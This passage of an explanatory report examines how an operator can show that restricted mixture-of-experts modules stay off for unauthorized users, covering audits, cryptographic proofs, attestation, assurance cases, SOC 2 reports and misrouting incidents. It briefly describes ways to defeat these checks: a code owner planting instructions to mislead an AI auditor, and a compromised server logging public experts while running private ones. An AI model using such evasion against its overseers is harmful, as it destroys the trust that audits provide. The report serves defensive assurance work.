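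Rowstron tried this on the public code of 21 computer science papers. The system classified the code as a full implementation in 18 cases when given the right paper, and in none when given a wrong one. Its answers to general questions about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, were less consistent. Those answers shouldn't depend on the paper, yet 18 of 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the paper. The system classified one program as complete, but a coding tool with full access found that its source files were empty.

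Audits with the right paper took between 20 and 85 minutes. Rowstron simulated the TEE and its attestation, and the auditor sent material to a Gemini model outside the TEE, so the test measures how well the questioning works but not whether the arrangement protects secrets. The code's owner can plant instructions to mislead the auditor. The signed record would preserve evidence of this, but the false verdict might stand until somebody examined the record.

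### Could a check show that private experts stayed off?

An identity test can't show whether the model's private experts ran, because Ben is using the right model either way. SUMMARK, for example, defines identity as a model's family and size. Liu's feature records can also miss the difference, because they come from a single layer (layer 14 in the smallest model). Huang and Singh's private experts are in the last two layers of their model, so for the same text, a record from any earlier layer would be identical with the experts on or off.

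Other checks could provide some evidence, though none of these studies tested them on a model with restricted modules:

| Check | What Ana must still trust | Are the weights secret? | Possible evidence about Ben's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with only the public weights | The verifier and its copy of the weights | Not from the verifier | Public weights alone explain the answer, within the tolerance |
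| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the proof-checking program | With FlashProve, but not with Sable | The answer is exactly what the model produces with the mask on |
| Random audits of committed routes | The secrecy of the audits, and the enclave or proof system | Yes | The recorded routes contain no private expert |
| Attested inference | The hardware maker and the measured code | Yes | The server used software that includes the mask |

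For the full proof, a developer would have to include the mask and the authorization decision in the function being proved. The proof would then cover every expert choice. It would be stronger evidence than a route log, because a false route would make the proof fail. Sable already handles Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Huang and Singh modified, but without a mask.

Even so, a proof covers only the answer, not everything the machine did. Song's paper states that the provider has proved that it holds a valid record of the computation, not which GPU did what. A server could run a private expert for Ben, discard the result and still produce a valid proof. Ben would gain nothing from the discarded result, so the proof would be enough for most purposes, but the claim that the expert took no part would be literally false.

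Song's own system would be a poor choice for this purpose because it hides expert routing from the verifier by design. Its error tolerance is also well above the small share of the computation done by private experts in two of 48 layers.

IMMACULATE's records already include expert choices. If the reference model applied the mask, a private expert would have a score of minus infinity, so rounding error could not explain its selection. The auditor could reject a request after one such selection instead of waiting for many suspicious positions. But an attacker who controls the server could record public experts while running private ones. The auditor would then have to detect the private experts by their effect on the token scores, which might be no larger than that of rounding.

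## What can an operator be told on this evidence?

The people responsible for an AI service usually don't read its code or logs. They rely on statements from engineers, suppliers and auditors, and repeat those statements to customers and regulators, so a claim that goes slightly beyond its evidence can end up in a contract.

### Six claims and what would refute them

The table lists six claims that somebody might make about Ana's and Ben's service, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

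| Claim | Evidence | What has to be trusted | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request was authorized | Token checks, the signed decision and the policy version | Identity and policy services, their keys, the customer's administrators, and the user's care of the credential | A stolen credential, or a permission that an administrator had already withdrawn |
| The loaded files match the signed manifest | Hashes of the bytes that the engine loaded, and an attestation report | The signing key, the verification code, the loader, and the kernel or chip maker | A file with a different hash, or an unlisted file that the engine read |
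| The restricted module did not run | Review of the masking code, tests, and execution counts from separate code | Mask compilation, routing code, GPU kernels, the labels on the experts, and the counters | One restricted expert running on one denied row |
| The log is complete | Record numbers without gaps, published chain values, and a match with the gateway's records | The gateway, the network rules that block other routes, and two recorders that don't fail together | One request or answer without a record |
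| User data was not retained | Source code, an attestation report that links it to the server, and searches of storage | Every program, supplier and employee with access to the readable text | One surviving copy |
| An unauthorized user cannot obtain the capability | Skilled testers' failed attempts to obtain it, and controls on tools and sharing | Every authorized user, every tool, and everyone who offers a similar model | One success by any route |

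The first two claims concern a particular request or file, so somebody can check them case by case. A single counterexample anywhere in the service would disprove any of the other four.

No claim in the table guarantees the next one. A complete log may record a violation, and a server that retains nothing may still have run the wrong expert. The claims can also conflict, because detailed expert routes support the third claim but are sensitive user data. An operator could tell customers, for example, that the service deletes prompts and answers within a day and keeps token counts for six months, rather than claim that it retains nothing. Even that statement depends on the operator finding every copy of the prompts and answers, because an engine that crashes may write part of its memory to disk, and a backup may preserve a log that the main system has deleted.

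### Why "did not run" doesn't mean "cannot obtain"

Suppose every control works and no restricted expert ever runs for Ben. He may still get what the operator wanted to withhold.

The unrestricted model may already have the capability. On ToolFailBench, for example, the public model solved 38 of the 54 tasks that the private experts solved. Huang and Singh warn operators never to market a denial as proof that a user can't elicit the underlying capability.

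Ana can also send Ben her answers, and no mask can prevent that. Contracts and monitoring may discourage sharing, but they influence people's behavior and do not change the non-participation claim.

Users can also reach restricted material through tools. If Ben's agent has a search tool that logs in to a database of restricted laboratory methods with the operator's own account, the tool returns the methods even though the mask keeps the private experts closed. The tool itself has to check Ben's permission, regardless of the model server's access decision.

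An operator can make a limited version of the last claim, for example that five specialists spent two weeks with the public model and its tools and failed to complete any of 20 listed tasks. Customers can then judge whether the specialists, the time and the tasks were adequate.

### What do 96 denials without a failure show?

In Huang and Singh's stress test, no private expert ran in any of 96 denied events. Suppose each event had the same independent chance *p* of failing. The probability of seeing no failures would be

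(1 − p)^96

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/96) ≈ 0.031

The 95% upper bound, roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, is therefore about 3.1%. For a service that denies 40 million requests a month, a 3.1% failure rate would mean about 1.2 million failures a month, so the bound is far too weak to support a claim of non-participation. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million denied events without a failure.

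Even 3.1% is optimistic, because the events weren't independent. Thirty-two of them were rows in just eight mixed batches, and a bug in the handling of batches could affect several rows at once. The bound depends on what counts as one trial:

| Unit | Number without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Denied event | 96 | 3.1% |
| Scenario | 64 | 4.6% |
| Family of scenarios | 8 | 31% |

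The Qwen system also ran 360 denied requests from ordinary tool-use benchmarks without executing a private expert. Adding them to the 96 lowers the bound to about 0.7%, but none of the 360 was an attempt to break in.

The larger problem is that the 96 events aren't a random sample. Huang and Singh designed them to be difficult, so ordinary requests might fail less often. But an attacker needs only one request that works and can then repeat it, so a flaw that affects one ordinary request in a billion could give them access every time.

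The claim that private experts never run for denied requests therefore rests on the code. A reviewer can follow the decision from the trusted metadata to the mask, and confirm that Ben's text can't change it and that the server excludes closed experts before selecting any. If each step holds for every possible input, the reviewer can conclude that the failure rate is zero without estimating it. Huang and Singh call the guarantee deterministic, conditional on the TCB.

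Tests still matter because reviewers make mistakes, but the variety of the tests is more informative than their number. If the code wrongly treated the text "false" as permission, a single test with that value would reveal an error that a thousand tests of something else would miss.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that careful reviewers missed. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding tool to delete old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. The bug made the tool delete reasoning on every later turn instead, so the model seemed forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments hid the symptoms, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

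That bug arose from the interaction of three systems and appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A small masking routine is easier to review, but the path that carries Ben's decision through the gateway, scheduler and cache also depends on interactions between systems.

### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim to its evidence through smaller supporting claims. Safety engineers developed the method for dangerous equipment. Britain began requiring a version for offshore oil platforms in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

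For Ana's service, the main claim might be this: on servers with manifest 6d20… and software measurement 51be…, no private expert runs for a request that policy version 12 denies, and no such request reuses anything a private expert computed. The argument assumes that nobody has compromised the TCB. It then needs support for each of the following:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
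|---|---|---|
| A denied or malformed decision always gives τ = 0 | Review of the code that reads the metadata, and denial tests | That code or the metadata format changes |
| τ stays with its request in every batch | Mixed-batch tests, and row counts from separate code | The scheduler changes |
| The server never selects a closed expert | Review of the order of steps and the size of each pool | A new checkpoint, or a policy with new tiers |
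| Only selected experts run | Counters in the GPU kernels, and authorized test requests that should raise them | A new kernel, compiler or driver |
| Denied requests reuse no private results | Attempts to reuse an authorized cache | A new checkpoint or new cache code |
| The reviewed code and weights are the ones running | The manifest check and an attestation report | A new checkpoint or software version |

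If all six supporting claims are true, a denied request starts with τ = 0 and keeps that value, so the server closes every private expert at each layer, runs only public ones and reuses only public results. Writing the argument down also makes gaps easier to find. For example, a reviewer might notice that none of the six claims rules out a second endpoint on the same server that runs the model without the mask. The operator would then have to add a seventh claim and find evidence for it.

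The expiry conditions prevent outdated claims and save work. A new checkpoint requires new hashes, a fresh check of which experts are restricted, and new cache tests, but it doesn't invalidate the review of the metadata code.

A new kernel can break a system whose weights and policy haven't changed. Before training the private experts on DeepSeek, Huang and Singh tried an 8-bit number format, but one operation failed when an expert received no tokens. This happens routinely under a mask, because a whole pool of experts may receive none. They switched to a 16-bit format and kept the failures in their records because they thought a single final "pass" would hide such changes.

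If version 13 of the policy only adds another employee to Ana's group, the masking evidence still applies, but the operator has to check the new permission. If version 13 introduces a separate tier for chemistry, a single Boolean can no longer represent the decision, and the operator needs new code, new tests and a new argument.

Huang and Singh provide something close to an assurance case for their own claims. For each claim, they list the evidence required, what they observed and a conclusion. They mark non-participation as "supported" and the broad usefulness of the private experts as "not supported". They also state that success on one claim can't make up for failure on another, so a better score on tool use would not offset one unauthorized execution.

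### How does a SOC 2 report compare?

Business customers are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report. Under SOC 2, a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

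The result is an accountant's opinion, though people commonly call it a certification. It comes with a description of the system and, for Type 2, the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Accountants call this work attestation, but it is unrelated to the hardware-signed reports used in attestation of computer systems.

Suppose an auditor picks 25 of the 400 permissions that an operator granted last year and finds a manager's approval for every one. By the zero-failure formula, the sample rules out a failure rate above roughly 11% with 95% confidence. This is evidence that managers normally approve access, and it supports the first of the six claims in the table, but it doesn't show whether the mask works. If the operator requires engineers to test the mask before each release, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but may not have the expertise to judge whether they would find a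 faulty GPU kernel.

The two documents also cover different periods. A Type 2 report for January to June describes how the company operated during those months, regardless of how many server versions it ran. The assurance case applies to one version and expires when that version changes, perhaps a week later.

SOC 2 offers an outside examiner and a familiar format. The operator's own engineers may write the assurance case, and they can easily leave out an inconvenient possibility, so someone independent should try to refute it. The operator can also use a SOC 2 report as evidence in the case, for instance to show that the company promptly removes former employees' accounts. Anyone relying on the report should check its scope, since it may exclude the cloud provider and may assume that customers operate certain controls themselves.

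### When requests reach the wrong server

Evidence about a server's files and software is useful only for requests that reach that server. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error in August 2025 began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the problem much worse.

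| Measure | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August | 16% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | About 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

The 0.8% and 30% figures are compatible because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of users. At a constant 0.8%, somebody who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. In practice, once a wrong server had answered a request, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users had many bad answers and others had none.

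Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform by 16 September. Its postmortem dates the Bedrock rollout to 18 September, a day after the postmortem was published, so the Bedrock date was presumably a forecast or a later addition.

The postmortem describes worse answers and doesn't report that anyone gained a restricted capability. But a manifest check on each server could have passed throughout, even though not all Sonnet 4 requests ran on the standard configuration. The servers that wrongly received requests may have held exactly the files they were supposed to hold.

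In a service that keeps restricted experts on a separate server, the same fault could break the security guarantee. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 8,000 of every million requests from Ben would reach Ana's server. If that server relied on the gateway to send only authorized requests, it would run the restricted experts for him. If it checked the authorization decision attached to each request, Ben would receive a refusal or a public answer.

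A few hundred random audits would probably detect the fault if its rate were 0.8%, but at 0.0004%, a 95% chance of detecting it would take about 750,000 audits. A more reliable method is to have each server add its manifest hash and configuration to the record of every request, and to compare them with those of the server the gateway selected.

Another approach is to make misrouted requests fail. An incident report from LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used gateway for AI models, describes follow-up requests that contained encrypted items tied to one organisation's API key. When the gateway sent them to a deployment with a different key, decryption failed and users got an error. The error was an outage for those users, but it also made the misrouting immediately visible.

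Anthropic's misrouted users got no such sign. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, a commentary on AI outages, notes that in both the 2025 case and the 2026 Claude Code case, the service returned valid responses and users noticed the decline before the company did. Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause, which is a drawback of the fifth of the six claims in the table.

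Some rerouting is deliberate. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automatic monitors detect signs of risky cybersecurity work in requests to GPT‑5.3‑Codex, OpenAI may send the traffic to GPT‑5.2, which is less capable in that field. The monitors sometimes flag legitimate work. API request logs identify the model that responded, so a customer can discover the switch. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) reported that it was automatically rerouting GPT‑5.3‑Codex traffic during a fault at its supplier. A log that records only the requested model would be wrong about which model responded after OpenAI's switch, and might be wrong after GitHub's.

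More serious reports from 2026 remain unconfirmed. cside, a security vendor, collected complaints that Claude had returned content from other people's requests on 5 June, during an incident that Anthropic's status page labelled "elevated errors". A developer made a similar complaint about Google's Gemini in a forum post, *generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, but could not establish whether caching was responsible. A customer can't reliably distinguish a leaked answer from one the model made up, but an operator with request IDs and cache tags in its logs could investigate.

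The 2025 postmortem also describes a fault in how some of Anthropic's servers chose the next token. They used a fast, approximate operation to find the highest scores, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August 2025. Expert routing also depends on finding the highest scores, so a similarly faulty operation there might select an expert whose score the mask had set to minus infinity.

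The bug also behaved differently when engineers had debugging tools switched on. Hooks that count expert calls could have the same effect, so a test that uses them may not match production. An operator who relies on such a test should also test the production build with only its normal counters, at the batch sizes that customer traffic produces.
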